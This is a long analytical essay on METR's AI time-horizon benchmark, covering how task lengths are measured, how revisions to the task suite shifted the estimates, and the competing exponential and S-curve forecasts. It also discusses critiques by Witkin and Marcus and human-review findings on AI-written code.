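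An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a day's work in every job, or half of all jobs. The people METR timed were new to the project, so an eight-hour task is closer to a day's work for a new hire or freelancer than for an experienced employee. Most jobs also involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score. For some work, a 50% success rate is useless. Kwa notes that where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot, automation may be worthwhile only at success rates of 98% or more. He adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a company can automate. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

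Horizons also differ between fields. METR's follow-up work found roughly similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. As an extreme example, Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the physical world at about two minutes, while its software horizon was about two hours. METR did find similar exponential growth in other fields, so policymakers have more reason to expect those fields to match software's rate of growth than its horizon length.

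The measure doesn't work in some fields, because it depends on longer tasks being harder for models and this isn't always true. OpenAI found no relationship between the price of a freelance programming task and a model's success rate, although price should be a reasonable guide to the hours involved, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why. On video-understanding tasks, METR found only a weak link between human time and model success. A weak link means a small β. If β were 0.1, a change of ten percentage points in the success rate would change the horizon by a factor of about 16, so the horizon would be little more than noise.

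### How much depends on METR's choices

Even for software, the number of hours depends on decisions METR could reasonably have made differently. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen the average task time by about 25%. Timing the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would shorten it.

Leaving out failed human attempts can make a task look shorter than it is, because a task that someone gives up on after three hours may well take longer than that. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. However, METR thinks its times are probably longer than professionals would need for similar work in their usual jobs, because the people it timed lacked background knowledge of the project. Some estimates suggest a specialist could be up to ten times faster, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are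 Wrong*.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, tested how much these uncertainties matter by accounting for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people had tried, and tasks that nobody had completed. Including the failed attempts lengthened the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings were all too long or all too short by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

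The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. We would expect this if the errors affect short and long tasks alike. If every task took twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double too, and the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. Kwa similarly argues that the trend covers several orders of magnitude, so it makes little difference whether GPT-2, the oldest model on the chart, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds.

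Errors that grow or shrink with task length would be more serious, and neither author could rule them out. If METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, as ErnestScribbler suspects it may have, the long tasks would look too short, and METR would be understating recent progress. Kwa relays a related concern from his colleague Tom Cunningham that, because METR estimated the length of most long tasks without timing anyone, a consistent error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. If the estimates were too high, progress would look faster than it was.

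The choice of tasks matters as well. In moving from the original suite to Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It also ran the models on different software. METR published both sets of estimates for models that it had measured twice:

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
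| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

When METR revised its task suite, GPT-5's time horizon grew by 55% and GPT-4's shrank by more than half, although the models themselves had not changed. The gap between the two went from a factor of 16 to 59. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but the revision made growth since 2023 look faster. Anyone comparing two horizons should therefore check that they come from the same suite.

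### Equal multiples are not always equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 to 30 minutes takes up as much space as one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Readers naturally see the two as equal progress. METR's formula likewise assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty, whether the task takes one minute or ten hours.

Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians, dropped that assumption. They used a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces, and estimated from the models' results how difficulty rises with human time. They found that METR's assumption is close to right except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. A model that can do many of the 3-minute tasks needs only a little more ability to do about as well on the 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours takes a much bigger improvement, although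 both are tenfold increases in task length.

To test their curves, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curves to four and predicted the results on the fifth, repeating this for each group in turn. Their curves did better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, so the case for their curves depends on the combined results for all 26 models.

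The correction mainly affects models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, which date from the GPT-4 period. Some of their corrected horizons fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the different methods give nearly the same curve, so the flat stretch is no reason to doubt the horizons of recent models.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to record the growth in ability on these tasks well, even if the minute labels on part of its vertical axis are inaccurate. The reanalysis also leaves the exponential trend intact. METR calculates horizons without using release dates, so the formula doesn't build in steady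 growth over time.

This gives the horizon an advantage over the index in the dispute Gregory Lewis raised about units. A minute is the same everywhere on the scale, and anyone can check how long a task takes a person. But minutes still have to be converted to ability, and that conversion has to come from data. Nguyen and Fithian addressed only the conversion. They assumed that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing for all of them. Both assumptions also affect construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people take it to measure.

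### When the models outgrew the tasks

METR mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but that models might manage within one or two years. By the start of 2026 it was running short of them. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This helped briefly, lowering the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

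The next Opus model, Claude Opus 4.6, undid the gain. In Lee's figures, it had an estimated horizon of 12 hours and an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so the upper end was five and a half times the estimate. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, so if horizons double every four months, the uncertainty spans about 15 months of progress.

The interval is so wide because few tasks are left to determine where the curve crosses 50%. METR calculates it by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples, with replacement, from its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. When a model solves nearly every task below eight hours, the result depends on which of the longest tasks the sample includes. In some samples, the model solved most of the long tasks, so the curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes about 30 hours. Kwa had already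 warned about this with the previous model, Opus 4.5, writing that he had no idea whether its true horizon was three and a half hours or six and a half.

He also noted that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models are all tested on the same tasks and a sample with unusually hard tasks lowers all their horizons. Even so, he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

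In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and a notice that METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that suite. A lower limit is still useful to a government that has agreed to act when models pass eight hours, since this model clearly has. It is much less useful for working out how fast AI is improving, because models with horizons of 17 hours and 100 hours would get the same result.

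One way around the problem is to use the 80% horizon, which is shorter and so stays within the range of the tasks for longer. Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from METR's chart as 4 hours, well below the 16-hour limit. Another way is to infer the horizon from a different measure. Naam reports that, among the models on METR's chart, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double roughly every 4.3 months. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index in this way to estimate that the most powerful available models could do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. But such an estimate depends on the relationship between the two measures continuing beyond the point where anyone can check it, and Naam argues that the real horizons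 for research work are far shorter.

### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. In the full title of their report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the new suite includes tasks that call for judgment and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one.

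The longer tasks made it possible to measure models that had exceeded the range of the earlier ones. Faisal (2026), relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The article gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with about four months in earlier estimates.

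If the 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week and the curve is as flat as Opus 4.5's, the 80% horizon would be less than four hours. Forty hours is more than three times the estimate for Opus 4.6, but it is within that model's interval of 5 to 66 hours, and the two figures come from different task suites. They are therefore weak evidence of continued growth by themselves, and the case for it depends on the whole series of models.

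Timing people on 40-hour tasks is very expensive. Four attempts at one task take 160 hours of skilled work, and four attempts at each of 50 such tasks would take 8,000 hours, about four years of full-time work for one person. Some people would fail, and METR would have to pay them too. Experts' estimates of task length are much cheaper, but errors in them would most affect the results for the newest models, and therefore the most recent part of the trend.

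The relationship between task length and difficulty may also change. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly straight line above 30 minutes, but they see no reason why it should continue for tasks longer than those in the old suite. Difficulty could level off again, say between a week and a month. Horizons would then rise sharply when models reached that range, even though their ability had improved only a little. If difficulty instead rose steeply there, horizons would seem to stall while ability kept improving at the same pace. A forecaster who saw only the horizons could easily mistake either pattern for a change in the speed of AI progress.

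For tasks that take people months or years, it isn't clear what the horizon would mean. Kwa observes that people usually do such work with others, whereas every task in the suite he was writing about was self-contained. A three-year horizon, he says, could mean that a model can replace someone on a three-year project if a manager gives it the usual feedback, or that it can do the person's job with no help at all. METR had no tasks in which a model works with a person over many exchanges, so he thinks the question of which meaning is correct has no right answer. Forecasts that extend the trend to horizons of months or years therefore depend on an unsettled definition as well as on the growth rate.

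## Fitting a trend and extending it

Forecasters would disagree about when models will reach a month-long horizon even if everyone agreed on what that meant, because they have to choose a growth rate and a type of curve. METR's data are consistent with several of each.

### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's doubling time depends heavily on the year the trend line starts. The table extends GPT-5's 214-minute horizon from August 2025 at four rates. METR published the first three in January 2026, and Faisal gives the fourth in his account of the November update.

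| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon in August 2026 | Horizon in August 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 13 hours | 170 hours |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 25 hours | 1,170 hours |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 61 hours | 18,000 hours |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 36 hours | 3,650 hours |

A full-time working year has about 2,000 hours. By 2028, the slowest rate leads to tasks that take a person a month of full-time work, and the fastest to tasks that take nine years.

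The forecasts for 2026 are much closer together and can already be roughly checked. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 13 months after GPT-5, and it can reportedly finish tasks that take people about a working week. For that date, a doubling time of 196 days gives a horizon of 14 hours, 131 days gives 28 hours, and 89 days gives 76 hours. If Astra's horizon is 40 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 has been about 112 days. METR measured the two models on different task suites, so this comparison can't establish the rate, but it is evidence against the seven-month one.

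The rates differ partly because the best horizon hardly moved in 2023. METR puts the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and the November version at 3.6. A line from the March version to GPT-5 gives a doubling time of 148 days, while a line from the November version gives 109 days. The horizons alone can't show whether those eight flat months were an ordinary slow patch that belongs in the average, or the last months of an older way of building models and should be left out.

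One odd model matters less in a long series, but a short, recent series better reflects how companies build models now. METR's original report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months. The essay *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported that estimate.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looks back on a forecast that required this choice. In January 2026 the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, wasn't sure whether growth had sped up, so she raised her median guess to 24 hours and put her 80th percentile at 40 hours. Extending the 109-day doubling time that METR's original suite gave for models since 2024 would have led to about 60 hours. By early March she thought her forecasts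 were much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings she expected for the whole year had apparently happened by February.

### What changes the rate besides AI

When METR moved to the Time Horizon 1.1 suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Extended over three years, the shorter doubling time makes the forecast almost five times as high.

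Besides changing the tasks, METR included fewer frontier models in the new series, 11 instead of 17, and ran them on different software. It thinks the software had a fairly small effect. When it ran five models on the old tasks with both kinds of software, the growth from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 was 31-fold with the old software and 45-fold with the new, which would shorten the doubling time by about a tenth. Much of that difference may be noise, though, and on the new tasks, the three models METR tested each got almost the same results with either software.

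The choice of models can matter as much as the choice of tasks. METR fits its trend to models that were the best available when they came out, but companies have stronger ones that they haven't released. METR's study of Anthropic included internal models and put the speed-up at 1.9 times. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an earlier estimate, without the latest internal models, was about 1.7. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph for several selections of models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matches the data quite well.

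A confidence interval does not account for any of these choices. METR's interval for the 131-day estimate, 107 to 161 days, comes from bootstrapping, so it shows how much the estimate would vary with another draw of similar tasks and runs. The starting year, the list of models and the type of curve stay the same in every draw. The old suite gave 165 days for the same period, outside the interval. METR's method also treats the human timings as exact, and ErnestScribbler found that allowing for their uncertainty widens the intervals for individual horizons by 14%.

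In the forecast for August 2028, an interval of 107 to 161 days corresponds to horizons between about 400 and 4,300 hours. The three starting years gave an even wider range, from 170 to 18,000 hours. To show the real uncertainty, a forecaster would do better to repeat the fit with each defensible starting year, task suite and list of models, and publish all the results.

### Why a slowdown shows up late

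All the forecasts in the table assume that growth stays exponential. It can't stay exponential forever, and the usual alternative is an S-curve. On a benchmark with a maximum score, results follow an S-curve even if AI progress doesn't slow, because scores have to level off near the maximum. A time horizon has no maximum, so if it followed an S-curve, that would be evidence that AI progress was slowing, unless problems with the longest tasks caused the levelling off.

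Let E be the value of the exponential at some date and K the ceiling. The S-curve that starts out along this exponential is

S = E / (1 + E/K)

While E is tiny compared with K, the denominator is almost 1 and the two curves are nearly the same. Once E is far above K, the S-curve is almost flat at K. The S-curve stops steepening and begins to flatten at its inflection point, where E equals K and the curve has reached half its ceiling.

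Suppose that the horizon doubles every four months at first and that the ceiling is 100 hours.

| Month | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 hours | 11.1 hours | 11% |
| 4 | 25 hours | 20 hours | 20% |
| 8 | 50 hours | 33 hours | 33% |
| 12 (inflection point) | 100 hours | 50 hours | 50% |
| 16 | 200 hours | 67 hours | 67% |
| 20 | 400 hours | 80 hours | 80% |

When the exponential reaches 10 hours, a tenth of the ceiling, the S-curve is only 9% lower. METR estimates GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, with a confidence interval from 117 to 480, so the true horizon could easily be half or twice as long. With errors of that size, no single model's result could reveal the slowdown until about the inflection point. Results from several successive models might reveal it somewhat earlier, because their errors partly cancel. But METR gives all the models the same tasks,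 and errors that come from the tasks don't cancel.

A slowdown appears in the doubling time sooner than in the shortfall. An S-curve's growth rate at any moment is the original rate multiplied by (1 − S/K), so in the example the doubling time has lengthened from four months to six by month 8, and to eight by the inflection point. But noticing this requires comparing horizons measured only a few months apart, and errors in both measurements affect the result.

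Early data also contain almost no information about the height of the ceiling. When the exponential reaches 10 hours, an S-curve with a 100-hour ceiling is at 9.1 hours and one with a 1,000-hour ceiling is at 9.9. METR could not measure that difference. Yet models would never reach three-week tasks under the lower ceiling, and could eventually do tasks of nearly six months under the higher one.

### An S-curve that flattened too soon

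In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the inflection point had already passed. They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, which put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, whereas METR's own S-curve had put it far in the future. Their curve typically missed a model's horizon by about 5 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

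The S-curve's smaller error is weaker evidence than it seems. An S-curve with a very high ceiling is practically an exponential, so when both curves are fitted by the same rule, the S-curve can't do worse on the data used for fitting. Its ceiling can also be adjusted to fit noise. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they had too little data to test their curves on models left out of the fit.

Ge and colleagues also used a different fitting rule from METR's. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts the same for an old model as for a new one. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes. METR had estimated a horizon of 5.4 minutes for the first GPT-4 and 173 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, from November 2025. When errors are measured in minutes, a 10% error on the newer model counts about ten times as much as predicting double the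 right value for GPT-4. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determined most of the curve.

Logarithms suit these data better because the measurement errors grow with the horizon. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 81 to 411 minutes, so a curve that passes within a few minutes of points this uncertain is probably following noise. Ge and colleagues say that comparing the two errors is unfair, since each curve was the best fit by a different standard. Testing both curves against later measurements would be fairer.

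Those measurements came quickly. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this fit was 6 June 2025. METR had estimated 94 and 109 minutes for the leading models released just before and just after that date, so the fitted curve's ceiling must have been around 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, cited at the start of January in AXRP's podcast episode *47* (2026), was already 289 minutes. That model was not among the 15, and its interval was wide enough that the curve could still have been right. METR then estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and even the lower end of that interval, a little over 5 hours, was well above the ceiling.

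The paper also contains a second model, which that result alone did not refute. It splits ability into two parts:

horizon = c × B × (1 + gR)

B stands for the basic language model and R for the reasoning that companies have trained models to do since 2024. Both follow S-curves over time, and c and g are constants. R applies only to reasoning models. The estimated inflection point was 21 November 2024 for B and 6 June 2026 for R. On this account, basic models were already levelling off when reasoning took over as the source of growth, which made total growth look steadily exponential. The projection stayed close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and flattened after that.

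This second forecast was also too low. Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes at METR's long-run rate gives a little over six hours for early July. METR's February estimate for Opus 4.6 was about twice that, though its interval extended down to five hours. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. R was supposed to be halfway to its maximum in June, so reaching the maximum could at most double the horizon. That puts the ceiling at around 12 hours, or somewhat higher if basic models were still improving a little. Astra's horizon of a working week is far above that, even allowing for the change of task suite.

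However, METR's seven-month line was also too low by then, and the second model was built to match the same data. The miss is therefore as much evidence about the growth rate as about the shape of the curve. An S-curve with a higher ceiling and a later inflection point would fit all the results so far, as some such curve nearly always will while growth continues.

Ge and colleagues said they aimed "to highlight the fragility of existing forecasts", and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They claimed more elsewhere, including in a conclusion that describes progress as "plateauing or possibly linear". The forecasts are indeed fragile. A single model, released less than three months after the last one in their data, was enough to overturn their own first curve.

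### How long trends usually last

The blogger Scott Alexander uses the paper as his main example in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential must eventually flatten, but objects that people keep expecting this to happen just when they are making the forecast. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off in countries where the decline then continued. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it kept growing at the same rate.

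These cases show that the mistake is common, but Alexander picked them because the forecasts failed. Estimating how often predictions of flattening are wrong would require counting the ones that came true as well. He also treats the paper as a straightforward prediction, although Ge and colleagues had said they were not trying to establish one.

For people who don't understand what drives a trend, he proposes a rule known as Lindy's Law, by which a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. The rule follows from assuming that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. Suppose it has lasted a years. It will last more than t further years only if the a years so far are less than a/(a + t) of its whole life. At a random moment, the chance of that is

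a / (a + t)

Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, so the trend's age, a, is 7 years. The chance that the trend lasts at least two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%. The chance that it ends within seven years is 50%, so seven years is the median remaining time. Alexander calls it the average, but the average is infinite because the formula gives so much probability to very long durations.

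The result depends on the starting date. Counting from GPT-1, which Alexander dates to 2017, lowers the chance of an end within two years to 18%. But he also says that the count should start when the trend last changed shape. If growth sped up in 2024, the present trend is about two years old, and the chance that it changes within two more is 50%. This figure is the right one for forecasts that use the 89-day doubling time, because they extend the faster growth. The change could be a slowdown or another speed-up.

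Measuring a trend's age in calendar time is also debatable. Suppose that progress depends on total spending and that annual spending triples every year. In two years, total spending since the start would be nine times what it is now. Applying the same rule to spending instead of years gives the trend a one in nine chance of lasting that long. Alexander is unsure what his formula means for AI, and his 22% is best read as meaning that the trend could end soon, but that this shouldn't be the default assumption.

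It is also unclear whether people look at trends at random moments. AI forecasts attract attention because growth has been dramatic. That attention might come more often late in a boom, but it might equally come early, when people first notice the trend. Alexander is more persuasive when he demands that anyone who expects a plateau either explain its cause or say why the rule doesn't apply to them.

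### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Some forecasters expect faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one is shorter than the last by a fraction s, infinitely many doublings fit into d/s months. With a first doubling of four months and a reduction of 10% each time, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the curve must fail before then, but it could be accurate for part of that time.

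Small changes in s greatly change when the limit arrives. It is 80 months away with a 5% reduction and 27 months away with a 15% reduction. Early data can hardly distinguish such cases. Three doublings take 12 months at a constant rate and 10.8 months with a 10% reduction, a gap of about five weeks, which METR's measurement errors would easily conceal. Zvi makes the same point about the new predictions for 2027 in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he says that slight differences in acceleration can shift the dates dramatically.

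In 2025, *AI 2027* used a faster-than-exponential curve that put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of the year. When GPT-5 came out in August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the curve and doubted that any model would have eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. The commenter was right about 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes, about a ninth of what the curve predicted. But Naam reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as four hours, which would mean a model reached that level only a few months late. METR had changed its task suite in between, which may explain some of the increase.

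METR's chart gives mixed evidence on whether growth is faster than exponential. Growth since 2024 has been faster than the long-run rate, which fits either a faster-than-exponential curve or a single change from one constant rate to another. If doubling times were still getting shorter, the November 2026 figure should be below the 89 days that METR found in January. It is about 110 days, though on different tasks. When METR compared a few curves in its original paper, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date.

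The main argument for continued acceleration is causal. AI systems are starting to help build their successors, so each improvement could speed up the next. Mother Jones quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. "Naively" is an important caveat, because such a projection assumes that the feedback gets stronger at the same pace and that nothing else becomes the bottleneck.

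### One technology after another

A long exponential can consist of several S-curves. Alexander's example is the airspeed record. Engineers improved propeller aircraft until the technology reached its limits, then did the same with turbojets and later engines. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop a successor.

Ge and colleagues model this pattern by multiplying several S-curves, one for each technology, with evenly spaced inflection points. They prove that the product grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last inflection point. In between, growth slows each time a technology matures. With five technologies and an initial doubling time of 4 months, the doubling time would lengthen to 5 months, then about 7, 10 and 20. In METR's data, the doubling time instead shortened after 2024. The proof assumes that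 every technology grows from the outset, but companies began training models to reason only recently.

If technologies arrive one at a time instead, the long-run rate depends on how often they arrive and how much each one adds. Suppose each multiplies the horizon by 32, which is five doublings. If one arrives every 20 months, the average doubling time is four months. If the next takes 40 months, the average over that period is eight months. Forecasters who extend METR's line for a decade are assuming that researchers will keep making breakthroughs at about the past rate. This has worked since 2019, but forecasters can't predict a gap between inventions from a chart of horizons. Ge and colleagues say that we can tell only from knowledge of the field whether another advance as large as reasoning is on its way.

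### Forecasting from causes

Alexander and his opponents agree that it would be better to understand what produces the trend. Epidemiologists can forecast when an epidemic will slow because they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. For AI, the causes of the trend include computing power (compute), the money to pay for it, training data and better methods.

To make a simple forecast of this kind, the forecaster estimates how fast the inputs will grow, then uses past results to convert that growth into capability. Suppose that the compute used to train the best models doubles twice a year, that better methods add the equivalent of one more doubling a year, and that each doubling of the combined input doubles the time horizon. The horizon then doubles three times a year, or every four months. If investors stop increasing their spending, and compute doubles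 only every two years as chips get cheaper, the combined input doubles one and a half times a year and the horizon doubles every eight months. Someone extending the old trend would miss this change until it appeared in the horizons.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that the time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success, will by then take up a sizable share of compute.

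Suppose a company uses 5% of its training compute for reinforcement learning, and each year it increases that compute tenfold while its total training compute grows fourfold. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 12.5% after one year, 31% after two and 78% after three. After that, the company has little compute left to move from other kinds of training, so reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the total.

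Tenfold growth a year means a doubling about every 3.6 months, which is also the rate in METR's November update. No sign of the slowdown had appeared by then, though 2027 will be a better test. The forecast is easier to check than a bare S-curve because it depends on a share of spending that companies know and could disclose.

Researchers also disagree about what caused recent progress. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI itself. The Indian Express reports that METR's researchers at Anthropic were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up there, and that they attributed most of it to AI. The two findings are partly compatible, since training compute is only one of several inputs. But they lead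 to different forecasts, because spending can't outgrow the economy for long, while help from AI could increase as the models improve.

The data supply is harder to forecast than either. Researchers have so far found new ways to generate training data whenever they seemed about to run out, and Alexander asks how long they can keep doing so. He also says nobody fully understands why more compute makes models better. A cause-based forecast therefore still relies on extrapolating the relationship between inputs and capability from past models to future ones, where it may not hold. Its advantage is that some causes are visible early. Companies plan data centres well before they train models in them, so outsiders could notice a fall in investment before it affected time horizons.

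## From benchmark tasks to real work and real risks

Even with the right curve and growth rate, a forecast would predict only how well models will do on tasks like METR's. Its usefulness to a labour ministry concerned with jobs, or a security agency concerned with attacks, depends on construct validity, meaning whether the tests measure what the ministry or agency needs to know.

Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* examines why billions of people were still writing their own emails when the best models had a horizon of about an hour, longer than most emails take to write. Some of these people may not have been using the AI they had. But Epoch AI also argues that horizons differ between kinds of work, and that requiring high reliability instead of a 50% success rate shortens them more than tenfold. METR's tasks also come with everything a model needs to solve them, while real tasks usually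 depend on information nobody has written down.

### How test tasks differ from a job

Suppose a company's payroll program has begun to underpay some staff. A benchmark designer could turn this into a task by giving a model the program and a clear description of the fault, then checking the repair with hidden tests. An engineer doing the real job has to find out who is affected, ask the finance department what the rules are meant to be, and decide whether to patch the old code or replace it. A colleague may be changing the same code at the time, and a wrong repair could leave some staff unable to pay their rent.

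METR's original paper lists five ways its tasks differ from real work, and Witkin quotes them in his critique. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. The model never has to deal with other agents and rarely has to manage a scarce resource. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the model changes it.

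Being able to repair mistakes can by itself make a model look much more dependable on a test than it would in a workplace where mistakes can't be undone. Suppose a job has 20 steps, a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. The model then succeeds 0.98²⁰ of the time, or about 67%. If it can notice and repair half its mistakes, the error rate per step is effectively 1%, and it succeeds about 82% of the time.

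METR also scored its tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that tend to make real work hard. No model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been METR's headline result. It would have been a better guide to what models could do at work in early 2025, but it doesn't apply to current models, because the best one in METR's original paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

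METR found that success rates had risen about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones. If that still holds, messiness delays each milestone but doesn't stop the trend. But even METR's messier tasks were tidy compared with the payroll job, so nobody can be sure that success rates are rising as fast on ordinary work.

### Memorised answers, a few engineers and the 50% bar

Witkin also objects to HCAST, the collection that supplied 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's original suite. METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST's tasks have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. Witkin managed to check 35 of the 46 task families that METR used. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

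Memorised solutions would make measured time horizons too long. They would also make growth look too fast if newer models had memorised more of them, and METR's published results don't settle whether this happened. Training a model on the same type of task could have a similar effect. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks lay in the range of a few hours that mattered most for comparing the leading models of 2025. Most HCAST tasks of that length were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had openly said it was targeting those skills. Such training makes a model better at real work in those fields, but it also makes the results a poorer guide to the model's abilities in other fields.

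Witkin's harshest criticism concerns the people whose times determine each task's length. METR recruited 140 engineers, mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and used 286 successful attempts, a sample Witkin considers far too small and biased. He also objects that METR paid by the hour, which rewarded slow work, though METR added bonuses for success and speed. Epoch AI thinks the pay had the opposite effect, encouraging people to guess quickly or give up early so they could move to tasks where they expected to earn more.

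It therefore isn't clear whether pay made the times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found that errors in the timings can change a horizon by more than a factor of two while barely affecting the doubling time. Witkin concludes that we can learn "almost nothing" from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace much of the workforce. He's right that the benchmark alone isn't enough to answer that question, but his criticisms are much weaker against the narrower finding that models were improving quickly at this type of software task.

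The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in response to METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview. He accepts that AI coding tools are a real advance. But he objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, that the graph covers only software development, and that tasks of a day or two do not cover the work of an engineer who oversees a project for months. He also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from tools added around the models, such as code interpreters and automatic checkers.

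METR partly addresses reliability with its 80% horizon, but it has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon. Reliability matters less when people can easily catch failures. A programmer who can tell within a minute whether code works can discard the half that fails, but a hospital can't do the same with drug doses set by a model. Marcus's point about tools matters less to policymakers, who have to deal with models and tools together, although it would matter for forecasts if developers were running out of useful tools to add.

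### When people judge the work

In August 2025 METR published *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, which compared automatic scoring with human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source software projects, and its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time. METR's reviewers found that none of the code was good enough for a project to accept as it stood. Even the code that passed the tests had faults such as missing documentation, too few new tests or poor formatting. The reviewers estimated that fixing this code would take another 26 minutes on average, compared with the roughly 78 minutes an experienced developer took to do a whole task.

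The code could still be useful. Starting from a passing attempt would save 52 minutes, and the model produced one 38% of the time, so the average saving would be about 20 minutes per task if failed attempts saved no time. But the developer would also have to instruct the model and check whether its code worked. If that took more than 20 minutes per task on average, using AI would make the work slower.

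Human reviewers have also checked fixes from SWE-bench, the bug-fixing benchmark discussed earlier. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers rejected half of the fixes that had passed the automatic tests, because the code was of poor quality or ignored the project's conventions.
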